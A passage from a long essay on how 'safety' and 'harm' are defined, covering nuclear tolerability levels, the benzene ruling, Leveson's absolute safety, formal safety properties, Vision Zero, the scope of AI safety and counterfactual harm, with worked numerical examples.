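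The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) explains in *Risk-informed regulatory decision-making* (2024) that neither the courts nor its own inspectors have a formula for "gross" disproportion. For high risks, ONR starts from a factor of ten, which comes from evidence to the Sizewell B inquiry. At that factor, the water company would have to spend up to £760,000 on scrubbers whose safety benefit is valued at £76,000, so it would have to install them. If the factor were two, the limit would be £152,000 and the company could leave the store as it is.

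ONR treats tolerability as a policy for directing its inspectors' attention. Apart from some statutory limits on radiation dose, the law doesn't require a nuclear risk to be tolerable. ONR may let an old plant run above the unacceptable level if the operator has no practicable way to reduce the risk soon and has a plan to do so later. Some stores of hazardous material can't be switched off, which fits Fischhoff and his co-authors' point that people choose between options.

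In July 2026 ONR published a draft of its *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026) with these levels for radiation accidents:

| Event | Unacceptable above | Inspectors seek no further improvement below |
|---|---|---|
| An individual dies | 1 in 10,000 per year | 1 in 1 million per year |
| Accidents at the site kill 100 or more people | 1 in 100,000 per year | 1 in 10 million per year |

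The 1 in 100,000 figure is a yearly risk, so a site that stayed at that level for 60 years would have about a 1 in 1,700 chance of killing 100 or more people over that time. Across ten such sites, the chance would be about 1 in 170. A yearly average can also hide a dangerous week of repairs, so ONR expects operators to justify periods of heightened risk separately.

ONR's unacceptable level for 100 deaths is also twenty times stricter than HSE's for 50. The number of deaths alone wouldn't explain such a large difference. ONR says it derived its accident levels from arguments at public inquiries and from UK policy statements on the risks of different activities.

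These levels may soon change. Inspectors currently seek no improvement if the dose to people off site is below 0.02 millisieverts (a unit of radiation dose) a year, and in a consultation document, ONR (2026) proposed raising that threshold to 0.1. ONR based the proposal on potential doses around nuclear sites, the accuracy of measurement, and a review of existing facilities and modern designs. It didn't cite a new finding about how much harm a given dose does.

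The *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* recommended that the government, not individual regulators, define the national standard for tolerable risk. In March 2026, the UK Government's response to the review promised an independent expert panel on how to interpret the scheme. According to *Nuclear industry and public invited to shape new regulatory principles* (2026), ONR expects to publish the final principles in December. It plans to update the risk levels once it has the panel's findings.

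### The benzene ruling

In 1980 the US Supreme Court had to decide what "safe" means in a dispute over benzene, an industrial chemical that causes leukaemia. Two years earlier, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) had lowered the limit in workplace air from 10 parts per million to 1. It assumed that no exposure to a cancer-causing substance was safe, so it required the lowest level that industry could feasibly achieve. In *Industrial Union Department v. American Petroleum Institute*, the Court struck down the new limit by five votes to four.

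Justice John Paul Stevens, writing for four of the five, held that "safe" doesn't mean risk-free. He pointed out that few people call driving a car or breathing city air unsafe, though both carry some risk. OSHA therefore had to show that workers faced a *significant* risk at the old limit before it could impose a new one. Justice Thurgood Marshall, writing for the dissenters, replied that the statute contained no such requirement.

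In Stevens's examples, a one in a billion chance of dying of cancer from a drink of chlorinated water clearly wouldn't be significant, but a reasonable person might well think that a one in a thousand chance of dying from regularly breathing petrol vapour was. The second risk is a million times greater, and Stevens left it to OSHA to draw the line between them. He said that OSHA needed substantial evidence for the size of a risk, but that whether a risk of that size was significant would be largely a matter of policy.

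OSHA later treated a 1 in 1,000 risk of death over a 45-year working life as significant, which is about 1 in 45,000 per year. HSE's limit for workers is also 1 in 1,000, but per year. OSHA uses its figure to decide when a risk is high enough to regulate, while HSE uses its figure to decide when a risk is too high to allow.

### Could acceptability be a matter of fact?

Stevens treated the size of a risk as a question of evidence and its significance as a question of policy, much as Lowrance had separated measuring risk from judging safety. The American philosopher Richard Rudner had already argued that assessing evidence involves values too. His paper *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) starts from the premise that scientists accept or reject hypotheses as part of their work. Since evidence never proves a hypothesis, they must decide how strong the evidence needs to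 be, which depends on how bad a mistake would be. They should demand much better evidence that a drug does not contain a lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles is free of defects.

We can put Rudner's point into numbers. Let *p* be the probability that a hypothesis is false, *a* the cost of accepting it if it is false, and *r* the cost of rejecting it if it is true. Accepting the hypothesis has the lower expected cost when *pa* < (1 − *p*)*r*, which is the same as

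*p* < *r*/(*a* + *r*).

If wrongly passing a batch of the buckles and wrongly rejecting it would each cost £1,000, an inspector should pass the batch whenever the chance that it is defective is below 1 in 2. If wrongly passing the drug would do £100 million worth of harm and wrongly destroying it would waste £100,000, the inspector should pass it only if the chance that it is poisonous is below about 1 in 1,000. A 1% chance that the batch is bad would therefore be low enough for the buckles but far too high for the drug.

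The American philosopher Richard Jeffrey replied in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (1956) that scientists can report how probable a hypothesis is without accepting it. For example, they can report the probability that a vaccine is free of live polio virus, and leave a doctor to decide whether to give it to a child and a vet to decide whether to give it to a monkey. A scientist who accepted the hypothesis couldn't serve both, because the doctor should insist on a higher probability than the vet.

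Rudner had anticipated this reply. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 0.999 has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 0.999. Jeffrey disagreed because being 99.9% confident of something is different from accepting a further claim about one's confidence.

Jeffrey seems right about an ideal scientist who has a probability for everything. But the engineers at the chlorine store have to decide which past leaks resemble this one, which model of the wind to use and when to stop looking for other causes. They can't attach a probability to every way those decisions might be wrong, though they can publish the decisions and let others redo the calculation, which comes fairly close to what Jeffrey wanted. Even then, his reply only leaves the value judgement to somebody else.

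The Swedish philosopher Niklas Möller objects to the separation on different grounds. In *Thick Concepts in Practice* (2009) he treats safety and risk as *thick concepts*, which describe and evaluate at the same time. "Cruel" is a standard example, since calling a man cruel to his dog both describes what he does and condemns it. Möller argues that the description and the evaluation form a whole, whereas the traditional account treats such a concept as a neutral description with an evaluation added. He also denies that risk can be reduced to probability and harm, partly because this leaves out how the harm is distributed and how well people know the probabilities.

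If Möller is right, the definition with blanks to fill in loses part of the ordinary meaning of "safe" because it splits the word into a probability and a limit. Someone who cared nothing for the villagers could still check whether the store met a limit of 1 in 10,000. But he would have trouble recognising a danger that whoever wrote the limit hadn't considered, because he wouldn't see why it mattered. This is a good reason to doubt that the definition is complete, but a weaker reason to stop regulators from using it, since villagers can challenge a limit more easily when it is written down separately from the estimate.

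### When the probabilities are poorly known

In *Analysing Safety* (2005), Möller objects to defining safety as the inverse of risk, a definition under which less risk always means more safety. In practice, every evaluation of risk is an estimate, and some estimates rest on much better knowledge than others. He concludes that a strictly objective concept of safety is unattainable and proposes an intersubjective one, which means roughly one based on knowledge that people can share and check.

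Möller, Hansson and Martin Peterson developed the argument in *Safety Is More Than the Antonym of Risk* (2006). Two footbridges might each have an estimated 1 in 100,000 chance per year of a deadly collapse. One is steel and follows a design that engineers have used for decades. The other is made of glued composite panels, and its estimate comes from a computer model. By the paper's argument, the steel bridge is safer because its builders know the probability better.

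Engineering practice gives this view some support. Engineers often make a beam several times stronger than the expected load requires, partly to guard against problems they haven't thought of. Möller's thesis *Safety and decision-making* (2006) argues that several such principles make full sense only if the aim of safety includes reducing uncertainty as well as risk.

Terje Aven, a Norwegian risk researcher, replied in *Safety Is the Antonym of Risk for Some Perspectives of Risk* (2009) that this depends on what "risk" means. If it means probability combined with harm, Möller, Hansson and Peterson are right. Aven prefers to define risk as the possible consequences of an activity together with the uncertainty about them. By his definition, the composite bridge carries more risk than the steel one, so safety is the opposite of risk.

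Both sides can agree that the steel bridge is safer, so the dispute is mostly about vocabulary, but it does affect anyone who drafts a standard. A drafter who uses ISO/IEC's narrower definition of risk has to add a rule about uncertainty, or the two bridges will get the same verdict. Aven's definition already includes uncertainty, but the drafter still has to decide how much it counts.

Suppose the limit for the composite bridge is a 1 in 10,000 chance of a deadly collapse per year. The engineers' best estimate is 1 in 100,000, but the glue might age badly, in which case the chance would be 1 in 100. As with the AI system that runs the city's grid alone, the best estimate passes and the cautious one fails. An average of the two possibilities can go either way:

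| Figure compared with the limit | Chance per year | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Best estimate | 1 in 100,000 | Safe |
| Average, with a 0.5% chance of bad glue | About 1 in 17,000 | Safe |
| Average, with a 1% chance of bad glue | About 1 in 9,000 | Unsafe |
| Upper bound | 1 in 100 | Unsafe |

The average weights each possibility by how likely the engineers think it is. With a 1% chance of bad glue, it is 0.01 × 1/100 + 0.99 × 1/100,000, or about 1 in 9,000. Engineers who use the average still have to choose how cautious to be, because the verdict here depends on whether the chance of bad glue is 0.5% or 1%, and they can hardly tell those apart if they have never seen the glue age. If they use the upper bound instead, they have to decide how unlikely a possibility must be before they can ignore it. Gaps this wide are common where nobody has a record of failures, as with estimates of the risk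 of human extinction.

ONR compares best estimates with its accident levels, because HSE's scheme was built on actual industrial data. Elsewhere in a safety case, it usually expects operators to make cautious assumptions where they are uncertain. By contrast, teaching material from the Open University describes a one-in-a-million risk estimate as an upper bound, with the actual risk probably much lower and possibly zero. Two companies could therefore both promise a risk of one in a million when one means a best estimate and the other an upper bound.

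Caution can also backfire. ONR warns that an overly pessimistic analysis of a severe accident may lead engineers to conclude, wrongly, that no further safeguard is worth having. If they assume that a reactor building always bursts, for example, a filter on its vents will look useless. But best estimates can miss cases where a small change in the assumptions makes the consequences far worse, so ONR wants operators to test how much their results change under different assumptions.

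ONR doesn't apply its numerical scheme to deliberate attacks, because an intelligent adversary's plans and actions don't fit numerical estimates of risk. Instead, it qualitatively assesses the threats, the vulnerability of the targets and the possible consequences. A safety target that covers deliberate misuse may need a similar exception.

The engineers can reduce the uncertainty through research, for instance by ageing samples of the glue in an oven. ONR expects operators to consider such work, but only as far as is reasonably practicable, so someone still has to decide when more research is no longer worth its cost.

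*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) places the choice of criteria for acceptable risk at the planning stage, before anyone analyses an AI system's risks. The rule for handling uncertainty should also be chosen then, because choosing it after seeing the estimates would be as hard to defend as choosing a limit after seeing the test results.

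## Absolute safety: definitions that name no tolerance

A water company can call its chlorine store safe if it is within the tolerated limit, even when the company expects the store to kill a villager every 25 years on average. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, objects to this use of the word. She defines safety as freedom from accidents or losses, without allowing for a tolerable number of them.

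### Leveson's reasons

One of Leveson's worries in *Safety III* (2020) is who decides which precautions are "reasonably practicable", since an owner who profits from a plant may judge this differently from a neighbour it could injure. She calls such questions *trans-scientific*, the nuclear physicist Alvin Weinberg's term for questions that people can state in scientific terms but science can't answer. She would keep the answers out of the definition of safety, so that everyone at least starts from the same definition.

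She also thinks it may be misleading to call something safe when serious losses remain likely. Leveson (2003), in *White Paper on Approaches to Safety Engineering*, repeats a story about the DC-10, an airliner whose cargo door had come open over Windsor, Ontario, in 1972 and again near Paris in 1974, when 346 people died. When an interviewer asked the head of the US Federal Aviation Administration how he could still consider the door safe, he replied that of course it was, because his agency had certified it. A defender of relative definitions can answer that the official was wrong by that standard too, because the door's risk far exceeded any limit the agency could have justified. Still, the story shows how easily people can come to treat "within the limit" as meaning "approved".

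Leveson compares safety to the security of a bank account. Hardly anyone would call an account secure if thieves broke into it only twice a month, or only an "acceptable" number of times. But the comparison is persuasive partly because two break-ins a month is a lot. Most people would call their account secure if thieves broke into one account in a million each year.

In a mailing-list thread, *WG: words you cannot use at GM*, Leveson called it ridiculous to define safe as "acceptably safe". Holloway (2014), a NASA engineer, replied that nothing is "safe" in the sense of having no chance whatsoever of harm. He thought it more honest to admit that engineers are always discussing an acceptable level of safety. He added that decades ago the public generally thought air travel was safe, even though it would not accept the accident rates of that time today.

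Leveson wrote in 2003 that nothing is absolutely safe. Her definition describes an ideal, and she proposes to measure how close a system comes to it. It is easy to tell which of two designs comes closer if one causes fewer losses of every kind, but many choices trade one loss for another. Leveson points out that hazards in medicine often conflict, because a treatment and the lack of it can both do serious harm.

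Suppose that among 1,000 heart patients, 50 will have a stroke this year and 5 a serious bleed if none of them takes a blood thinner. If they all take one, 17 will have a stroke and 15 a serious bleed. If a bleed is as bad as a stroke, the drug cuts the total from 55 to 32. If a bleed is four times as bad, the drug raises the weighted total from 70 to 77. Doctors can't tell which option is closer to the ideal of no losses until somebody has weighed strokes against bleeds.

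Leveson says that engineers don't classify systems as safe or unsafe. In her view, a system that has had no losses has behaved safely so far, and any prediction about its future is a matter of risk. A record without losses is a poor guide to the future, and Leveson (2026), in *Safety-III*, blames most major accidents on the overconfidence that follows success. An official deciding whether to license a new plant therefore can't rely on her definition and has to use an estimate of risk.

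The best practical reason for keeping the ideal is that it discourages engineers from stopping too early. Hansson (2006), in *Safe Design*, imagines a ship so unlikely to sink that lifeboats would cost over a billion dollars for each life they were expected to save. He thinks a good engineer should fit them anyway, because the calculation may be wrong. An engineer working to a numerical limit might stop before adding lifeboats, while one aiming at no losses would have a reason to fit them. But she would also have a reason to fit a second set and a third, so she would still need a way to decide when to stop.

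### The list of losses comes back

Leveson's definition contains no tolerance, but nobody can apply it without a list of losses. Her textbook *Safeware* (1995) defines an accident as an undesired and unplanned event that results in at least a specified level of loss. Ladkin notes in an article on her terminology that people have to specify what they consider a loss and how large it must be for the event to count as an accident. In Leveson's later textbook, *Engineering a Safer World* (2012), the loss must be unacceptable to the stakeholders, the people with an interest in the system. The customer usually defines what counts as an accident, though occasionally a government does. By 2026 Leveson was defining safety itself as freedom from losses that the stakeholders identify as unacceptable.

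"Unacceptable" here describes the kind of loss, not its probability, so this definition still differs from the one in ISO/IEC's guide. But it again depends on choosing what to protect. *Engineering a Safer World* lists seven such losses for a spacecraft designed to study an icy moon. One is the death of people on Earth. Another is killing or mutating any organisms that live on the moon, and another is carrying microbes there that a later mission might mistake for native life. Failing to collect the scientific data would count as an accident even if nobody was hurt and nothing broke. A space agency that cared only about people could adopt the same definition of safety with a much shorter list, and it would not count losing the data or killing the moon's organisms as accidents.

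In the definition with blanks to fill in, Leveson's approach gives every loss on the list a tolerance of 0 and every other loss a tolerance of 1, so leaving a loss off the list gives it the highest possible tolerance. For a robot that services the Space Shuttle's heat-shield tiles, *Engineering a Safer World* ranks damage above *x* dollars as more serious than damage below *x*, and someone has to choose that threshold.

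The robot also has a safety policy similar to NASA's. Its designers must eliminate or mitigate every hazard that could injure people or damage the Shuttle, but they only have to make a "reasonable effort" with hazards that could damage only the robot or objects in the work area. If they can't eliminate a hazard, they must document it and present it to the customer for acceptance. Leveson left judgments about what is reasonable and acceptable out of the definition of safety, but the designers and the customer still have to make them.

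Identifying hazards takes judgement too. *Engineering a Safer World* restricts hazards to states the system should never be in, such as two aircraft flying closer together than the minimum separation. If every state that could lead to an accident counted as a hazard, being in the air would be one, and air traffic control could remove it only by grounding all aeroplanes. Somebody had to choose the minimum separation, and a larger one would make collisions rarer but leave room for fewer flights.

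A stricter definition has the opposite fault. *Safeware* defines a hazard as a state that will inevitably lead to an accident if conditions in the environment are bad enough. Ladkin built a toy model with 27 possible states and found one from which an accident follows half the time. Under this definition, that state is not a hazard because the accident isn't inevitable even in the worst conditions, although it may happen at the next step.

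### Whether "safe" works like "flat"

Holloway's appeal to practice suggests that Leveson uses the word in an unusual sense, but there is some linguistic support for her usage. In *Scale Structure, Degree Modification, and the Semantics of Gradable Predicates* (2005), Kennedy and McNally sort adjectives by whether their scales have an end. One test is whether "completely" sounds natural with the adjective. "Completely tall" is odd because there is no greatest possible height. "Completely safe" sounds natural but "completely dangerous" is odd, so they class safety as a scale with a top and no bottom.

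Adjectives whose scale has an end usually take that end as their standard. A straight rod, for example, has no bends at all. Kennedy and McNally don't say outright that "safe" follows this pattern, and they allow exceptions to it. If "safe" does follow it, only something with no danger at all is strictly safe.

People call things safe that carry some danger, just as they call a theatre empty when three people have turned up. The philosopher Peter Unger argued in 1975 that such remarks are strictly false, though useful. He reasoned that hardly anything is flat, because a close enough look will reveal bumps. David Lewis replied in 1979 that the standard of precision shifts during a conversation. A cyclist can truly call a road flat. If someone then brings up microscopes, the road stops counting as flat, but the cyclist's earlier remark is still true.

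Another of Kennedy and McNally's tests seems to count against Leveson. If the floor is drier than the countertop, then the countertop is not dry, because "dry" applies only at the top of the scale. But if a steel footbridge is safer than a composite one, it doesn't follow that the composite one is not safe, and people ordinarily say "Both are safe, but the steel one is safer." Either speakers allow for some danger when they say "safe", or they use the word loosely so often that the test cannot reveal its strict meaning.

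Boholm, Möller and Hansson (2015), in *The Concepts of Risk, Safety, and Security*, coded and compared the grammatical and lexical contexts in which "safe", "secure", "risky" and the related nouns appear. They found that people use "safe" and "safety" in so many senses that a single definition would be extremely difficult, and that "risk" rarely has a numerical meaning in everyday language. They also found that "safer" is common, though this doesn't settle the dispute. Everyday English is therefore equally weak support for a definition that forbids all danger and for one that sets a limit of one in a million.

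Even if Unger was right, someone who speaks loosely has to judge how loosely. An accountant can call the theatre empty when three people are inside, but a firefighter deciding whether to search the building can't. Likewise, an engineer who loosely calls a reactor safe is ignoring some amount of danger, and people who live nearby will want to know how much.

### Proofs that nothing bad happens

Computer scientists have a definition of safety with no room for loose talk. In 1977 Leslie Lamport distinguished requirements that something bad never happens, which he called *safety* properties, from requirements that something good eventually does. Bowen Alpern and Fred Schneider made the idea precise in *Defining Liveness* (1985). They treated a program's behaviour as an endless sequence of states, called a *run*, and a property as a set of permitted runs. A property *P* is a safety property if,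 for every run σ that is not in *P*,

there is a number *n* such that no run starting with the first *n* states of σ is in *P*.

In other words, any violation shows up after a finite number of steps, and nothing the program does later can undo it.

Take a controller for the traffic lights where two roads cross. The bad event is that both lights are green. The lights start red, and the controller follows two rules:

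- If both lights are red, it may turn one of them green.
- If a light is green, it may turn that light red.

The first rule applies only when neither light is green, so it leaves exactly one green. The second rule can only reduce the number of green lights. Since the lights start with none green, no sequence of steps, however long, can make both green, which proves the safety property. If a programmer left out the check that both lights are red, the controller could go from red and red to green and red, and then to green and green, and those three states are enough to show the violation.

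"Each road eventually gets a green light" is a different kind of requirement, which Alpern and Schneider call a *liveness* property. No finite run can violate it, because the light might still change later. A controller that keeps both lights red forever satisfies the safety property but is useless to drivers.

This definition allows no tolerance. A single run with two green lights violates the property, however rare such runs are. A requirement that both lights turn green in at most one run per million isn't a property in Alpern and Schneider's sense, because nobody can tell from a single run whether the controller meets it.

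Somebody still has to say what is bad. The definition doesn't require the bad event to be harmful, so "The lights never turn green on a Tuesday" is a safety property too. Like the proof about the lift doors, the proof about the lights holds only in a model that somebody has chosen, here one in which each lamp shows the colour the controller has set.

Even if the lamps work, a cyclist who enters the junction in the last second of green may be there when the other road gets its green light. The designer can keep both lights red for a while between greens. At four metres per second, a cyclist needs five seconds to cross a junction 20 metres wide. Allowing for slower cyclists requires a longer pause, which delays everyone, so the designer has to decide how slow a cyclist to allow for. Once she has put that speed into the model, she can prove that no cyclist in the model is caught in the junction.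 She has still accepted some danger to slower cyclists, and a reader who sees only the proof won't notice it.

### Zero as a goal

Hansson claimed in a 2012 article that safety is an inherently inconsistent concept. Many people believe that flying is safe, that nothing safe kills its users, and that airliners occasionally crash and kill their passengers, but these beliefs can't all be true. Applying ISO/IEC's definition means dropping the belief that nothing safe kills its users, while applying Leveson's strictly means dropping the belief that flying is safe. Either choice gives a consistent definition, so a standard can be clear even if everyday usage is inconsistent. But a company that tells the public its product is safe should expect some people to take this as a promise that it will hurt nobody.

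A government can also keep absolute safety as a goal without claiming to have reached it. In 1997 the Swedish parliament adopted Vision Zero, a road-safety policy whose long-term goal is that nobody dies or suffers serious injury in a traffic accident. Earlier policies had more or less openly accepted some deaths in exchange for mobility.

In 1996, Emmit Nelson, who chaired an American construction-industry task force on accidents, gave a reason for setting a goal of zero injuries. Suppose a firm with 100 employees had five serious injuries last year, and its owner sets a goal of no more than two. Each employee can now think that an injury to himself would be within the plan. This is a good reason to aim for zero, but the owner still has to decide whether the scaffolding is sound enough to open the site tomorrow.

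The goal led Sweden's road administration to build more roundabouts, which slow traffic, and towns gained the power to lower speed limits to 30 kilometres per hour. On some main roads a barrier now separates the two directions of traffic, and a middle lane serves each direction in turn so that drivers can overtake. This design cuts deaths by about 80%. Road deaths nationwide fell from 541 in 1997 to 221 in 2019, though safer cars also contributed to the fall.

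Vision Zero also puts some losses ahead of others. It gives priority to preventing deaths and serious injuries, and doesn't aim to prevent every accident that causes only light injuries or property damage. Sweden could have eliminated road deaths and serious injuries immediately by closing its roads, but it kept them open. Swedish officials who hold that no road death is acceptable therefore still have to decide how fast people may drive and which roads get a barrier first.

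## Harm: which losses count, and compared with what

Even a target of zero, such as Sweden's for road deaths and serious injuries, depends on which losses count and what baseline they are compared with, and people disagree about both.

Suppose a school's AI tutor never injures anyone or breaks anything, but it sometimes mocks a struggling pupil, who is then miserable for a week. It also sets easier work for pupils who write in a regional dialect, because it mistakes dialect for lack of ability. The school's governors want to know whether the tutor is safe.

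### Which losses count

Safety engineers have traditionally considered only physical damage, and by that standard the tutor is safe. Fearnley, Cairns and colleagues (2025), in *Risk of What?*, give several reasons for this focus. Nearly everyone agrees that a broken leg is bad, so regulators who stick to injuries avoid political arguments. Physical damage is also easier to see and measure than most other losses, and older machines could do little other harm.

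Fearnley and her co-authors would add psychological harm. They point to social media, where evidence of depression and eating disorders among users led governments to rethink online safety. Britain's Online Safety Act of 2023 defines harm as "physical or psychological". They would count any emotional or mental suffering or distress, including passing frustration. An annoying program can still be safe, because they also ask whether the risk is acceptable. The tutor's mockery is therefore a harm, and whether it makes the tutor unsafe depends on how often it happens and how badly it upsets pupils.

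They would not add *systemic harms*, widespread losses to communities or institutions such as racial discrimination or the erosion of democracy. Their main reason is that these harms are hard to test for. Pupils who get easier work may leave school with worse qualifications, but this takes years and also depends on teachers, employers and politicians, so testers can't tell from the tutor's answers whether it will happen. They also fear that safety engineers would become responsible for almost everything that can go wrong in a society.

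This is a good reason to doubt that engineers can estimate the long-term damage, but a weaker reason to leave it off the list, since a loss can matter even if nobody knows how to measure it. The governors could also easily test part of the problem by submitting the same essay in dialect and in standard English and comparing the exercises that come back.

*Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence* (Fearnley and Habli, 2025), a later paper by two of the same authors, traces how the word has widened. The psychologist Nick Haslam introduced the term *concept creep* in 2016 for the gradual expansion of concepts related to harm. "Bullying" once meant repeated, intentional aggression by a child against a weaker one. It expanded *horizontally*, to new kinds of behaviour such as shunning a colleague at work, and *vertically*, to milder behaviour such as a single unkind act.

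Fearnley and Habli start from the engineers' definition of safety, which limits harm to human health, property and the environment. They count severe psychological injury, such as trauma, as already part of health. They argue that the meaning of "safety" in AI has since expanded horizontally, to new kinds of harm such as systemic injustice and existential risk, and vertically, to milder harms such as low mood and anxiety. By that measure, the proposal in *Risk of What?* is a vertical expansion.

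Extinction is less clearly a new kind of loss. An AI system that killed everyone would be unsafe even by the oldest list of harms, which includes death. Fearnley and Habli's better point is that existential risk also covers outcomes in which people survive but lose their agency, which a list of injuries would leave out.

Fearnley and Habli don't say whether expanding safety to cover more kinds of harm is good or bad overall. The expansion encourages assessors to look for more dangers and pushes people who write safety cases to say which harms they have considered. But it has also split researchers into factions, and Fearnley and Habli warn that if "everything is a safety issue", the word "safety" stops being useful in practice.

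In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) propose the broadest scope, counting research as AI safety if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from the development and deployment of AI systems. This defines a field of research, not a safe system, but applied to the tutor, it would exclude no kind of harm in advance.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue mainly against people who would restrict the field to future catastrophes. They reply that most technical research on AI safety consists of experiments on existing models, and that much of it applies to small and large harms alike. A language model can produce both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because of what its training text contained. They also argue that funders who ranked projects only by how much harm each would prevent would still put work on catastrophes first whenever it prevented the most. A rule that always put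 catastrophes first would change the ranking only when other work would prevent more harm.

That argument assumes that funders can compare a small chance of extinction with thousands of unfair loan refusals. If they tend to neglect dangers that have never happened, a separate budget for catastrophes might prevent more harm. Harding and Kirk-Giannini also acknowledge that research in the field largely takes for granted which outcomes are harmful, so their definition can't help the governors find out whether easier work is a harm.

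In *The risks of expanding the definition of 'AI safety'*, Albergotti (2024) quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has warned about extinction from AI for more than a decade. Yudkowsky wants one name for stopping AI from killing everyone and another for making sure banks use it to lend fairly. Alondra Nelson, who led work on the White House's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, told Albergotti that "AI safety" had always been a broad term and that some people were trying to narrow it. If she is right, the meaning of "safety" has broadened less than Fearnley and Habli think, because they measure the change from the engineers' definition, while she measures it from early work on algorithms.

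Whether a model meets a safety standard depends on which harms the standard covers. *Contesting AI Safety* (Wang, 2024) compares the Blueprint, which covers discrimination, with SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that focused on mass casualties and huge financial damage. A model could meet either standard and fail the other.

Each group would give up something by yielding:

- Engineers who accepted every systemic harm might never finish an assessment, and an argument about politics could delay a verdict on brakes.
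- Critics of discrimination who accepted the physical list would have to let the school advertise its tutor as safe while it held back dialect speakers.
- People worried about extinction would lose a word that has drawn money and attention to their cause.

The governors can avoid some of this conflict by naming the loss each time. They might report that the tutor is safe with regard to injury but not distress. Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, a group concerned with extinction from AI, gave Albergotti similar advice about being precise. The governors still have to decide whether distress is a reason to switch the tutor off.

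### Worse off than what?

Even governors who agree that poor schooling is a harm may disagree about whether the dialect speakers have been harmed in this way. After a year with the tutor, these pupils might read better than they would have without it, but worse than they would have if it had set them the same work as everyone else.

The most widely accepted definition of harm, the *counterfactual comparative account*, is that an event harms a person if she would have been better off overall had it not happened. Richens, Beard and Thompson adopt this account in *Counterfactual harm* (2022) and try to solve two problems that the philosopher Ben Bradley raised in 2012.

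Defining harm as making someone worse off than they would otherwise have been creates two problems. The first concerns failures to benefit. Suppose Alice decides not to give Bob a set of golf clubs. He would have been happier with them, so this definition implies that she harmed him, which seems wrong. The second concerns pre-empted harms. Suppose Alice steals Bob's clubs a moment before Eve would have stolen them. Bob would have lost them anyway, so the definition implies that Alice did him no harm, which also seems wrong. A company that released a dangerous AI model a week before its competitor could likewise argue that the harm would have happened anyway. Claims about *marginal risk*, the risk a model adds to what would exist without it, invite this second problem.

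Richens and colleagues deal with the gift by comparing what Alice did with a *default action* that someone specifies. If her default is to give Bob nothing, she hasn't harmed him. But if she works in a golf shop and Bob has already paid, the default is to hand over the clubs, and she harms him by keeping them. For the theft, they count only the direct effect of Alice's action on Bob and keep Eve's behaviour fixed. Eve actually stole nothing, so without Alice's theft Bob would have kept his clubs.

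These solutions give the intuitive answers, but only after somebody has decided what Alice owes Bob and which effects to leave out. Richens and colleagues describe another pair of cases that shows the difficulty more clearly. In one, a thief takes a dollar from Bob, which prevents a more skilful thief from taking two. In the other, a bystander who can't rescue Bob from a torturer shoots him so that he dies without pain. The two cases have the same causal structure, yet the thief seems to harm Bob in a way that the bystander doesn't. If that intuition is right, causal facts alone don't determine who has harmed whom.

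### A formula with a default action

Richens and colleagues turn the account into a formula. Let *a* be the action someone took, *y* its outcome, *ā* the default action, and *U* a measure of how well off the affected person is. Leaving out her circumstances, which the full version includes, the harm is

*h*(*a*, *y*) = Σ P(*ā* would have led to *y\** | *a* led to *y*) × max(0, *U*(*ā*, *y\**) − *U*(*a*, *y*)),

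where the sum runs over every outcome *y\** that the default might have produced. For each one, the formula takes the amount by which she would have been better off, or zero if she wouldn't have been, and weights it by its probability. Averaging *h* over the possible outcomes of *a* gives the expected harm before anyone acts.

Their example is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest, half of whom survive anyway, so 80% survive. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills the other 20%, so its survival rate is the same. If *U* is 1 for a patient who lives and 0 for one who dies, the expected harm is the probability that a patient dies but would have lived under the default. With no treatment as the default, the expected harm is 0 for treatment 1 and 0.1 for treatment 2, because half of the 20% it kills would have recovered without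 treatment.

Richens and colleagues replace *U* with *U* − λ*h*, where λ sets how much extra weight a decision-maker gives to avoiding harm. They tested this on a statistical model of aripiprazole, a drug for schizophrenia, with a dose of zero as the default. A dose somewhat below the most effective one reduced the expected harm by 90% and the drug's effect by only 2%. Users of the method have to choose both λ and the default.

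### One treatment, three baselines

Suppose an AI system at a hospital prescribes treatment 1 to 1,000 patients. The hospital could instead have given them its standard care or the best care available anywhere. The numbers for those two alternatives are invented:

| Patients | Number | No treatment | Standard care | Treatment 1 | Best available care |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recover in any case | 500 | live | live | live | live |
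| Need treatment, and any will do | 200 | die | live | live | live |
| Standard care fails them | 100 | die | die | live | live |
| Treatment 1 fails them | 60 | die | live | die | live |
| Need the best care | 40 | die | die | die | live |
| Beyond help | 100 | die | die | die | die |
| Total survivors | | 500 | 760 | 800 | 900 |

Whether the system's policy is harmful depends on the column with which the hospital compares it:

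| Baseline | Patients who die but would have lived | Expected harm | Change in survivors |
|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 0 | 0 | +300 |
| Standard care | 60 | 0.06 | +40 |
| Best available care | 100 | 0.10 | −100 |

If the hospital tolerates an expected harm of 0.05 per patient, the policy is safe compared with no treatment and unsafe compared with either kind of care. If the hospital looks only at the number of survivors, the policy also passes the comparison with standard care, because it saves 100 people whom standard care would have lost and loses 60 whom standard care would have saved. Richens and colleagues prove that the change in expected well-being always equals the expected benefit minus the expected harm. The hospital therefore also has to decide whether saving one patient can make up for losing another.

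Richens and colleagues suggest comparing a medicine with a placebo, and a possibly negligent decision with standard clinical policy. The families of the 100 patients whom the best care would have saved might object to both comparisons, especially if the hospital had the better drug in its pharmacy. If the drug existed only in a laboratory abroad, the hospital could more plausibly say that it had failed to benefit these patients but had not harmed them. As in the golf shop, the baseline depends on what the hospital owes its patients. Designers who penalise an AI agent for changing the world also need a baseline for what the world would otherwise have been like.

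The baseline can also change what the hospital should do. Suppose the best care is unavailable and the hospital sets λ at 1, subtracting one life from an option's score for each patient that option harms. If the baseline is standard care, treatment 1 scores 800 − 60 = 740 and standard care scores 760, so the hospital keeps standard care and 40 more patients die than under treatment 1. If the baseline is no treatment, neither option harms anyone, so the hospital chooses treatment 1, which scores 800 to standard care's 760. Combining an aversion to harm with standard care as the baseline therefore favours existing practice.

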